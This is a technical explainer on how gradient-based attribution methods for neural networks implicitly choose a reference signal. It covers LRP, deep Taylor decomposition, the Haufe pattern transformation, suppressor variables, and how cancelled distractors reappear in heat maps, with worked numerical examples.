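# The choice of reference signal in gradient-based input attribution for neural networks

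## What do gradient-based attribution methods compute, and where does a reference enter?

An input attribution method explains a single output of a trained neural network by gieach feature of one input a score for its contribution to that output. If the input is a photograph and the output is the network's score for "boat", each pixel receives a number, and colouring the pixels by their numbers gives a heat map. Red usually marks pixels that raise the score, and blue marks pixels that lower it. Engineers use these maps to check whether a network relies on the boat itself or on an incidental pattern in the training data. Scientists use them to look for patterns that a network has learned from chemical or biological measurements.

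A feature's contribution to a network's score is measured against an alternative, called the reference. Saying that a pixel added 0.3 to the score, for example, implies a comparison with a black pixel, an average pixel, or perhaps the same picture with an object removed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every additive method needs a reference, "implicitly or explicitly". Some methods let the user choose it, while others build it into the formula, where it is easy to overlook. A built-in reference can determine whether the heat map shows features that the network relies on or clutter that it cancels before producing its output.

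### Neurons, layers and gradients

A neuron takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant b, the bias:

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Most networks in this literature then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A neuron is active if its sum is positive and silent otherwise. Treating the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1 simplifies the algebra, because w·x then includes the bias.

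A deep network is a chain of layers of such neurons. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the final layer has one neuron per class, which outputs that class's score. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. A softmax function usually turns the class scores into probabilities, but attribution methods tend to start from a class's score before the softmax. We call this score f(x).

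The gradient of f with respect to the input is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which measures how fast the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expresses each derivative as a sum over all paths from feature i to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. A ReLU has slope 1 when its neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, so every path through an inactive neuron contributes zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network is therefore a linear function of its input plus a constant from the biases. This is why much of the theory starts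 from the linear model y = w·x, whose gradient is w.

### Function, signal and attribution

Heat maps that look alike can depict different things. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes maps of the function, the signal and the attribution.

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this gradient to explain image classifiers, in the form of a saliency map. For a network that detects cars, the map shows what would make an image more or less of a car. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) contrasts this with the more basic question of what makes the image a car, which the map leaves open. Ancona and colleagues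 illustrate the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow into a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. Ranking the investments by gradient therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

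Kindermans and colleagues write the input as x = s + d, where the signal s is the component that varies with the output and the distractor d is the component that carries no information about it. A well-trained neuron with weights w and output y satisfies w·s = y and w·d = 0, so the signal accounts for the whole output. Attempts to visualize the signal began with DeConvNet, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus presented in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which stimuli excite a given part of a network. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a variant, Guided Backprop, which produced cleaner images than DeConvNet in the paper's experiments.

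DeConvNet and Guided Backprop backpropagate as the gradient does except at the ReLUs, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The ordinary gradient sets the backward value to zero wherever the ReLU output zero on the forward pass. DeConvNet ignores the forward pass and sets the backward value to zero wherever that value is negative. Guided Backprop sets it to zero in either case. A linear model has no ReLUs, so all three methods return its weight vector w, which describes the function. Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternNet, which instead learns the direction of the signal from data.

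An attribution map combines function and signal. In the linear model it is w ⊙ s, the elementwise product of the weights w and the signal s. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition all produce attributions without being given s, so each has to use something in its place.

### Gradient times input and its hidden zero

The simplest attribution multiplies each partial derivative by the value of the feature:

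rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, observe that gradient × input is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. Moving from x to the zero input changes feature i by −xᵢ, so the gradient at x predicts a total drop in the output of Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The method credits each feature with its own term of this sum, so it uses the zero input as a reference even though the formula doesn't include one explicitly.

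For some networks the estimate is exact. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles every sum in it and so doubles the output; in general f(tx) = t·f(x) for any positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and setting t to 1, gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

so the scores add up to the output with nothing left over. This property is completeness: the attributions sum to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value at the reference. Sarpong and Commey state that gradient times input has it only when f is linear. That is too strict, since the derivation covers every bias-free ReLU network, however deep. With biases a gap opens, which closes again if each bias counts as an input with a score of its own.

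Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, arrives at the same formula from a different starting point. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and pass it down the network one layer at a time. They call the scores of the neurons relevances, and they require the relevances of every layer to add up to the same total. Their basic rule, now usually the z-rule, divides the relevance rⱼ of neuron j among its inputs in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

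rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, and k runs over all inputs of neuron j. The z-rule contains no derivative, but for networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling (layers that pass on only the largest of a group of values) it gives exactly gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. The proof goes layer by layer from the output to the input. Suppose the relevance of neuron j equals its output times the gradient of f with respect to that output. This is true at the top, where the relevance is f and the gradient is 1. For an active neuron, the denominator Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ equals the neuron's output, so the two cancel. This leaves xᵢ times a sum of weights times gradients, which by the chain rule is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The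 supposition therefore also holds one layer down, and the same step repeats down to the pixels.

The equivalence depends on the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues found that for the sigmoid and the softplus, which are not zero when their input is zero, a numerically stabilised form of this rule concentrates its scores on a few features and fails to give meaningful maps.

### Choosing a root point means choosing the signal

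Deep Taylor decomposition makes the reference explicit. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduces the method with a photograph of a building among trees. The reference is the same photograph with the building blurred away, so that the score for "building" falls to zero. Subtracting the reference from the photograph leaves only the building. Multiplying this difference, pixel by pixel, by the gradient at the reference gives a heat map that covers the building and leaves out the trees and the sky. The heat map therefore depends on the choice of reference. Montavon and colleagues ask for a reference that removes the object and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible, but for a whole network, searching for the nearest such image is slow and may fail.

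They therefore carry out the expansion separately at every neuron, where a reference is easy to find. In the notation of Kindermans and colleagues the rule for one active neuron is

r_below = [ w ⊙ (x − x₀) / (w·x) ] · r_above

The neuron has inputs x and weights w. The number r_above is the relevance it receives from the layer above, and r_below lists the shares it passes to its inputs. The root point x₀ is a reference for this one neuron and must satisfy w·x₀ = 0. The shares then always add up to r_above, because w·(x − x₀) equals w·x.

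The condition is weak, as a small example shows. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 1) and inputs (3, 2), so its weighted sum is 8, and it has 8 units of relevance to distribute.

- With the root point (0, 0), the inputs receive 6 and 2.
- With (−0.2, 0.4), the closest point to the input at which the sum is zero, they receive 6.4 and 1.6.
- With (−1, 2), the first input receives all 8 units.
- With (3, −6), the second input receives all 8.

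The neuron, input and output are the same in each case, and all of these attributions satisfy completeness, so nothing in the neuron itself determines which one is right.

Kindermans and colleagues point out that a root point x₀ must satisfy w·x₀ = 0, as the distractor does in a well-trained neuron. Choosing x₀ therefore amounts to declaring that x₀ is the distractor and the remainder, x − x₀, is the signal. Gradient times input and the z-rule set x₀ = 0, so they treat the whole input as signal, with no distractor. This assumption is hard to believe for a photograph, because it means, according to the 2016 paper by Kindermans and colleagues, that the data contain no noise and every direction in them is informative.

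Other choices of root point give other rules. The w²-rule uses the nearest point at which the neuron's sum is zero. The line from x to that point is parallel to the weight vector w, so the rule treats the part of the input that lies along w as signal and gives each input a share proportional to its squared weight. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop make the same assumption about the signal. The z⁺-rule is for inputs that cannot be negative, such as the outputs of earlier ReLUs. It shrinks the inputs with positive weights until the sum reaches zero and leaves the others unchanged. The zᴮ-rule is for pixels, which have a smallest and a largest possible value. It moves each pixel towards whichever of these two values gives the neuron a lower sum.

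In the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues tried two of these rules on the same network, which had a single hidden layer of 400 neurons and had learned to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Both rules put most of the relevance on the correct digit and conserved the total. The w²-rule produced blurred maps that did not quite line up with the strokes. The zᴮ-rule's maps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and followed it well. Montavon and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on a small network, but the rules differed only in their root point, so that must explain the difference. Zero is also not a neutral reference, since the pixels ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white and an all-zero image would have been dark grey.

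Even the plain gradient fits the scheme, though barely. The same paper derives a map of squared derivatives from a reference an infinitesimal step away from the input. The output at the reference is then almost the same as the output at the input, and the map divides up only the small difference between them.

PatternAttribution, the attribution counterpart of PatternNet, learns its root points from data. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) use a baseline, which is a reference for the whole input rather than for a single neuron.

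| Method | What it treats as signal | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | an infinitesimal step along the gradient | a point right next to the input |
| Gradient times input, LRP z-rule | the whole input | zero |
| w²-rule; by implication DeConvNet and Guided Backprop | the part of the input along w | the nearest point where the neuron's sum is zero |
| z⁺-rule | a fraction of each input with a positive weight | the input with those values shrunk until the sum is zero |
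| zᴮ-rule | the distance from less exciting pixel values | the input moved towards those values until the sum is zero |
| PatternAttribution | the part along a direction learned from data | whatever remains of the input |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | the input minus the baseline | a whole input of the user's choice, often all zeros |

### When a heat map is uninformative

A complete attribution map can still be uninformative. Montavon and colleagues give two mock methods in the 2015 paper, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both are complete, but neither helps explain the output, and real methods fail in less obvious ways.

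Some maps look like noise, with positive and negative scores scattered over neighbouring pixels. Ancona and colleagues saw this in every gradient-based method they ran on Inception V3, a large image classifier, and found that the methods were also poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the network's output score. A noisy map may still be accurate, because a network may really depend on scattered pixels. Ancona and colleagues also warn that people favour maps that match their expectations.

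Other maps merely reproduce the input. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, regardless of how the network uses it, so for a white digit on a background of zeros, only the digit's pixels can get nonzero scores. Some of the map's sharpness comes from the image itself, though Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much. If the entire input counts as signal, a visualization of the signal is just the original image, which Kindermans and colleagues call uninformative about how the network operates.

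A map can also stay the same whichever class it is supposed to explain. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same on a photograph of both animals, they may show the edges in the picture, but they cannot explain either score. Guided Backprop may have this problem, because Sarpong and Commey report that its maps look much the same after random numbers replace the network's weights.

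## Why do a model's weights not show the signal it detects?

Even in a linear model with two inputs, the gradient can highlight a feature that contains no signal. For such a model, the gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backprop all return the weight vector w, so their maps are misleading in the same ways as the weights.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings. One channel might pick up the brain response a researcher is looking for, mixed with a much stronger heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the heartbeat channel from the mixed one leaves the brain response, so the best linear model gives the mixed channel a weight of 1 and the heartbeat channel a weight of −1. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of the response would wrongly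 conclude that the heartbeat channel contains it too.

### Filter and pattern in two dimensions

Kindermans and colleagues write the same situation as a formula for the data:

x = a_s y + a_d ε, with a_s = (1, 0) and a_d = (1, 1)

Here y is the quantity that the model should extract, a number between −1 and 1, and ε is normally distributed noise that is independent of y. The term a_s y is the signal and the term a_d ε is the distractor. By coordinates, x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε. The weight vector w = (1, −1) extracts y exactly, because

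w·a_s = 1·1 + (−1)·0 = 1

w·a_d = 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0

and so w·x = y, however large the noise. If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, for instance, the input is (2.5, 2) and the model outputs 0.5.

The weight vector acts as a filter that specifies how to extract the output from the input. The pattern a_s is the direction in input space along which the data vary when the output varies. The filter (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart. No other model would do better on these data, so poor training does not explain the difference.

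In two dimensions, the conditions w·a_s = 1 and w·a_d = 0 determine the filter completely. Only one line is perpendicular to the distractor, so the distractor alone determines the line on which w lies. All that the signal direction can change is the length of w and which way it points along that line. Some examples:

| Signal direction a_s | Distractor direction a_d | Filter w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
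| (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

As the distractor's direction changes, the weight on x₂ ranges from −2 to 1, even though the signal is only in x₁. When the signal's direction changes instead, the filter stays on the same line. The signals (1, 0) and (2, 1) even lead to the same filter, so nobody could tell the two data sets apart by inspecting the weights, although x₂ contains signal only in the second case.

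With many features, a single distractor no longer determines the line the filter lies on, and Kindermans and colleagues say only that the distractor "largely" determines the direction of the weights. They still conclude that the signal's direction cannot be inferred from the weights alone and has to come from data.

A larger weight doesn't mean that an input carries more signal. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes of measurements with averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the class averages differ only in x₁. The noise in x₁ and x₂ is negatively correlated, and the optimal linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ doesn't change the difference between the class averages, but it reduces the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42. In their sample, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

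### Recovering the pattern

The pattern is easy to compute from a sample of inputs and their outputs. Suppose that the signal is ay for some unknown direction a. The rest of the input, x − ay, should then be distractor and carry no information about y. For a linear model this means that it has zero covariance with y:

cov[x − ay, y] = cov[x, y] − a var[y] = 0

and therefore

a = cov[x, y] / var[y]

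In the example, ε is independent of y, so cov[x₁, y] = cov[y + ε, y] = var[y] and cov[x₂, y] = cov[ε, y] = 0. Dividing both by var[y] gives a = (1, 0), the true signal direction. Each entry of a is the slope of a simple regression that predicts one feature from the output, whereas the filter predicts the output from all the features together.

Haufe and colleagues prove a general version for a linear model with n features and K outputs, which brain researchers often call the Haufe transformation:

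A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹

- W has n rows and K columns, and each column is the filter for one output.
- Σ_x is the n × n covariance matrix of the features.
- Σ_s is the K × K covariance matrix of the model's outputs, and Σ_s⁻¹ is its inverse. (The s here stands for the vector of outputs, as in the paper.)
- A has the same shape as W, and each column is the pattern for one output.

The derivation starts from a forward model, x = As + noise, which describes the data x as patterns A times outputs s, plus noise that is uncorrelated with the outputs. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives cov[x, s] = AΣ_s. The outputs are filtered inputs, so cov[x, s] also equals Σ_x W. Equating the two expressions and multiplying on the right by Σ_s⁻¹ gives the formula A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹.

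For a single output, the formula for the pattern becomes a = Σ_x w / var[y]. In the two-dimensional example, Σ_x has the rows (var[y] + var[ε], var[ε]) and (var[ε], var[ε]). Multiplying it by w = (1, −1) cancels the var[ε] terms and leaves (var[y], 0). Dividing by var[y] gives the pattern (1, 0) again.

When a model is fit by ordinary least squares, its filter is Σ_x⁻¹ cov[x, target], so Σ_x cancels in the formula and the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target. Haufe and colleagues point out that the pattern can therefore be computed without fitting the model. They add that this equivalence is not exact for regularized models, and that the transformation is also useful when there is no known target to correlate the features with.

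### When the filter does point along the signal

Isotropic noise has the same variance in every feature and no correlation between features, like the electronic noise of separate but identical sensors, so no choice of weights can cancel it by subtracting one feature from another. It adds variance to the output in proportion to the squared length of w, and the best filter is therefore the shortest w that satisfies w·a_s = 1. That vector is a_s divided by its squared length, which points along the signal. If the data contain isotropic noise and no structured distractor, the gradient of a linear model does show the pattern.

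Most data lie between the case with only a distractor and the case with only isotropic noise. Suppose the two-dimensional example has a distractor of variance σ² and isotropic noise of variance τ² in each feature. The best filter is then proportional to (σ² + τ², −σ²). This is (1, −1) without the isotropic noise, (1, 0) without the distractor, and (1, −0.5) if the variances are equal. Kindermans and colleagues measured neurons in a deep image classifier and argue that such networks operate largely at the distractor end of this range.

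Since the pattern a is proportional to Σ_x w, it has the same direction as the filter w whenever multiplying w by Σ_x changes only its length. Haufe and colleagues are therefore not quite right to state that weights can stand in for patterns only if the features are uncorrelated. The condition holds when the noise is isotropic, even if the signal appears in several features and so correlates them. It generally fails when the features are uncorrelated but have unequal variances.

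### Suppressor variables

In the example, x₂ is a suppressor variable, an input feature that is statistically independent of the target but improves prediction by helping to remove noise from other features. If y and ε have the same variance, x₁ alone explains half of the variance of y, x₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it.

The term comes from psychological testing. Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, trace it to Horst in 1941, who set three conditions: the variable has no correlation with the outcome, it correlates with another input, and it increases the variance that the regression explains. Later authors widened the meaning. According to Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, Conger's influential 1974 definition turns on whether a variable increases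 the regression weights of other variables, so that even a variable that correlates with the outcome can qualify. Work on attribution has gone back to the narrow meaning. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cites both Conger and Friedman and Wall, but applies the term to features with no relationship to the target at all. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

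Real suppressors are rarely completely uncorrelated with the target. Pandey and Elliott describe a regression that predicted the salaries of administrators at private educational institutions. Level of education had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary, but adding it to the model raised the explained variance from 22% to 36%.

Suppressors and distractors are easy to confuse. A distractor is a component of the data that can spread over many features. In the example, it is (ε, ε), which is present equally in x₁ and x₂. A suppressor is one of the model's input features. Here x₂ is a suppressor because it contains only the distractor, and the model can use it to remove the distractor from x₁.

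Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model that predicts the disease may have to correct each reading for the patient's age. If the baseline rises with age, a linear model will give age a negative weight, and a doctor who read the weights as findings about the disease might conclude that growing old protects against it. In photographs, lighting, weather or an object that partly covers the one of interest can act as suppressors.

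Unlike a suppressor, a confounder correlates with the target, because it influences both the target and an input. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), the causal diagram for a suppressor has arrows from the target and the suppressor into x₁, which makes x₁ a "collider". The target and the suppressor are independent, but they become dependent once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 2.5, then learning that x₂ is 2 leaves 0.5 as the only possible value of y. A model that relies on a confounder may fail on data where the correlation is missing, whereas a weight on a suppressor is harmless as long as the noise keeps its structure. The weights don't distinguish the two cases, and experiments are needed to determine whether attribution methods do.

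### What the pattern formula assumes

The formula's only strict mathematical requirement is that the outputs be linearly independent, since Σ_s otherwise has no inverse. When they are, the formula returns a pattern, but further conditions must hold for that pattern to be the signal's.

The signal has to enter the features linearly, because covariance measures only linear dependence. If y is distributed symmetrically around zero, a feature equal to y² would get an entry of zero in the pattern, although y determines it completely. The distractor also has to be uncorrelated with the target. If a patient's heart beats faster whenever the brain response occurs, the heartbeat channel will appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate brain processes that occur together.

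A less obvious condition is that the model must be accurate. If a model ignores x₂ in the example and outputs x₁, then w = (1, 0) and the output is y + ε. When y and ε have the same variance, the formula gives the pattern (1, 0.5). The feature x₂ has a substantial entry despite having no signal and no weight, because the noise left in the output correlates with it. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its patterns. The sample must also be large enough to estimate the covariances reliably.

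### Patterns in brain research

Whether to look at the filter or the pattern depends on the purpose. A device that lets a paralyzed patient communicate needs accurate outputs, and the filter is enough for that. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the activity is, and Haufe and colleagues warn that classifier weights could lead the surgeon to remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

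They tested the transformation on simulated recordings from an 8 × 8 grid of sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The signal and the distractor overlapped in one corner of the grid, and the distractor also occupied a second corner alone. Logistic regression gave large weights to sensors in the second corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable over 100 simulated data sets that they would have passed a significance test. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern averaged 0.44. Penalizing large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After the transformation, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the models. The simulated data were linear, as the formula assumes, so this is close to a best case.

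The true pattern in a real brain is unknown, but physics can be used to check an estimated one. Activity in a small brain region produces a smooth, predictable distribution of voltages on the scalp, which electroencephalography (EEG) records. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the EEG of a person resting with closed eyes, and found the single source that best explained each filter and each pattern. The sources fitted the patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. The patterns' sources also lay in regions already known for such rhythms.

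The transformation has since become routine. Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues applied it in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* (2021) to a system that turned one patient's brain activity into audible, though not yet intelligible, speech. The transformed weights were largest in frontal areas, and Angrick and colleagues conclude that the system relies mainly on these areas. This goes a little further than the method allows, because the transformed weights show where the extracted signal appears in the recordings, not which recordings the model needs to extract it.

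In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) examined classifiers that detect from EEG whether a person is imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. An arrow on a screen tells the person which hand to imagine moving, so a classifier might succeed by recognizing the brain's response to the arrow. To look for this shortcut in one classifier, which combined the electrodes with a standard linear method, they converted its filters into patterns, because a filter's weights may also reflect noise that it has to remove. (When a method has as many filters as electrodes, the Haufe transformation simplifies to the transposed inverse of the filter matrix, which is the version they used.) For most people, the patterns were very similar whether or not the recording included the moment when the arrow appeared. For some, including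 it produced patterns over the parietal electrodes, towards the back of the head, where the response to the arrow is strongest.

For two deep networks, Trocellier and colleagues used saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead. On one of their two data sets, these maps highlighted the parietal electrodes during the first half second after the arrow appeared. The maps alone don't prove that the networks used the arrow, because a large gradient at an electrode could also mean that the network uses that electrode to cancel noise. The accuracies are better evidence, because including the arrow's appearance raised the networks' accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points, while the linear classifier's accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

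## Why does content that the network cancels reappear in the heat map?

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a map of weights into a map of contributions, but it doesn't remove the distractor. A neuron cancels a distractor when the distractor's contributions sum to zero. The heat map shows each contribution before they are summed, so each one still appears at full size.

### The arithmetic of cancellation

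Gradient times input and the LRP z-rule treat the whole input as signal, so for a linear model their attribution is w ⊙ x. Since x = s + d,

w ⊙ x = w ⊙ s + w ⊙ d

The distractor d has no effect on the output because the entries of w ⊙ d sum to w·d = 0, but the individual entries are generally not zero. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of z-rule maps to these entries, because the forward pass sums them and so cancels the distractor, while the elementwise multiplication in the backward pass leaves them unsummed.

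In the two-dimensional example, x₁ = y + ε, x₂ = ε and w = (1, −1). With y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the numbers are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 2.5 | 2 | |
| Signal's share, w ⊙ s | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distractor's share, w ⊙ d | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Attribution, w ⊙ x | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |

A heat map would colour x₁ deep red and x₂ a blue almost as deep, although x₂ contains no signal and four fifths of the score for x₁ comes from the distractor.

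Completeness holds, because 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, but it only constrains the sum, and the distractor adds nothing to the sum however large it is. With ε = 200 the attribution would be (200.5, −200). With ε = −2 it would be (−1.5, 2), so both signs flip while the output stays at 0.5. Someone comparing the maps for ε = 2 and ε = −2 might conclude that the model had opposite reasons for the same output. Averaged over many inputs with the same y, the scores approach (0.5, 0) if the noise averages to zero, but a heat map is computed for a single input.

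The scores are still arithmetically correct. Setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0.5 to 2.5, as its score of −2 implies. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) accept that the z-rule validly decomposes the function the network computes, but they reject its assumption about the signal.

Integrated gradients, a more elaborate use of the gradient, doesn't solve the problem. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, fed the same kind of data to a small ReLU network whose output rises with the signal until it levels off at 1. On this plateau the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives both features a score of zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, which includes points below the plateau. For a signal of 2 and ε = 2, the input is (4, 2), and with a baseline of zeros the method gives scores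 of (2, −1). These sum to the output of 1, but x₂ still gets a nonzero score even though it is pure noise.

### From one neuron to a whole network

The z-rule works backwards one layer at a time, and the distractor enters the heat map at the layer where the network cancels it. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, one that copies x₁ and one that copies x₂, and an output neuron that subtracts the second from the first. For the input (2.5, 2), the hidden layer still contains the whole distractor, and the output neuron removes it. On the way back, the z-rule splits the output's relevance of 0.5 into 2.5 for the first hidden neuron and −2 for the second, and these pass their scores on to the inputs. The scores grow relative to the output as the output gets closer to zero. If y were 0.01, the scores would be 2.01 and −2, and their absolute values would add up to about 400 times the output.

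Extra layers don't help, because the z-rule still reduces to gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues show that each hidden neuron's value cancels out of the calculation and affects the map only by determining which paths are active. This holds only if the z-rule's denominators include the biases but no stabilizing constant, and the relevance starts from the score before any softmax or sigmoid.

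The assumed signal for the whole network is therefore the original image, including everything that later layers discard. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is a linear model with the gradient g as its weight vector, so its heat map is g ⊙ s + g ⊙ d.

In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of added noise. The z-rule's maps were crisp without noise, partly because the background pixels were zero, and got worse as the noise increased. The gradient alone changed little, so most of the deterioration must have come from multiplying the gradient by a noisy input. However, the noise was independent in each pixel, so the network could not subtract it. The experiment shows that noise in the input reaches the map, but it doesn't test what happens when the network cancels a structured distractor.

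### How far the argument carries

The argument assumes that w·d is exactly zero. Real networks probably don't achieve this, and they shouldn't when the input contains other noise. If each feature in the example also has independent noise with the same variance as the distractor, the best filter is (1, −0.5). The input (2.5, 2) then gives an output of 1.5. The distractor contributes (2, −1) to the attribution, which sums to 1, or two thirds of the output. This part of the map reflects a real error in the output, and a method that removed the distractor from the map completely would hide that error.

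In a nonlinear network, it is also less clear what the signal and the distractor are. Kindermans and colleagues define them separately for each neuron and combine the results into one explanation. For example, water might be a distractor for a neuron that detects hulls but signal for one that detects the sea. A ReLU discards negative sums, so the weights have to cancel the distractor only for inputs that activate the neuron. They therefore let each neuron have a different signal and distractor for positive and negative sums.

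If the network with two hidden neurons uses ReLUs, it cancels the distractor as long as x₁ and x₂ are both positive. With y = 0.5 and ε = −0.2, the input is (0.3, −0.2), so the second hidden neuron outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.3 instead of 0.5. The gradient at (2.5, 2) is zero in the direction of the distractor, but this guarantees only that small changes to the distractor from that point don't affect the output.

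The distractor's scores sum to zero, so adding up the scores within each region of an image removes its contribution if the cancelling pixels are in the same region. This fails if the network subtracts one corner of the image from another, or if someone takes absolute values before adding, which turns 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 into 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

Kindermans and colleagues summed scores over patches of 9 × 9 pixels for VGG-16, an image classifier. They replaced the patches with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence in its original prediction fell. A faster drop suggests a better map. Even with scores summed over patches of this size, treating the whole input as signal worked only slightly better than the w²-rule, and much worse than PatternAttribution, which learns the signal from data.

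Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) had more success with a related idea in *Saliency Strikes Back*. Their method, FORGrad, removes fine detail from a map, in effect by taking a weighted average around each pixel. On a similar test, in which they removed or inserted pixels in order of their scores, this improved every gradient-based method they tried. They chose the amount of smoothing to maximize the score on this test, though on separate training images. The improvement doesn't show that the removed detail was cancelled distractor, because smoothing suppresses fine-grained noise of any origin.

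### Other sources of noise

The plain gradient is noisy even before multiplication by the input, so w ⊙ d can't be the only source of noise. Cancellation may still play a part. For example, a filter that ignores an image's overall brightness must have weights that sum to zero, so some are positive and others negative. But researchers have proposed several causes that don't involve a distractor.

**Local fluctuations.** Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to be meaningful. They changed an image so slightly that the first and last versions looked identical and the network classified every version correctly. The partial derivatives for a single pixel nevertheless varied considerably along the way. ReLUs make this likely, because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. SmoothGrad averages the gradient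 over n copies of the image, each with its own random noise δₖ:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + δₖ)

Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found these maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients in a random sample of 200 images. They call their explanation a conjecture.

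SmoothGrad can help separate the possible causes. The gradient of a linear model is w everywhere, so averaging it changes nothing, and multiplying the average by the input still gives (2.5, −2) in the example. Whatever SmoothGrad removes from a deep network's map must therefore come from differences between the gradients at nearby inputs, not from the kind of cancellation that occurs in the linear model.

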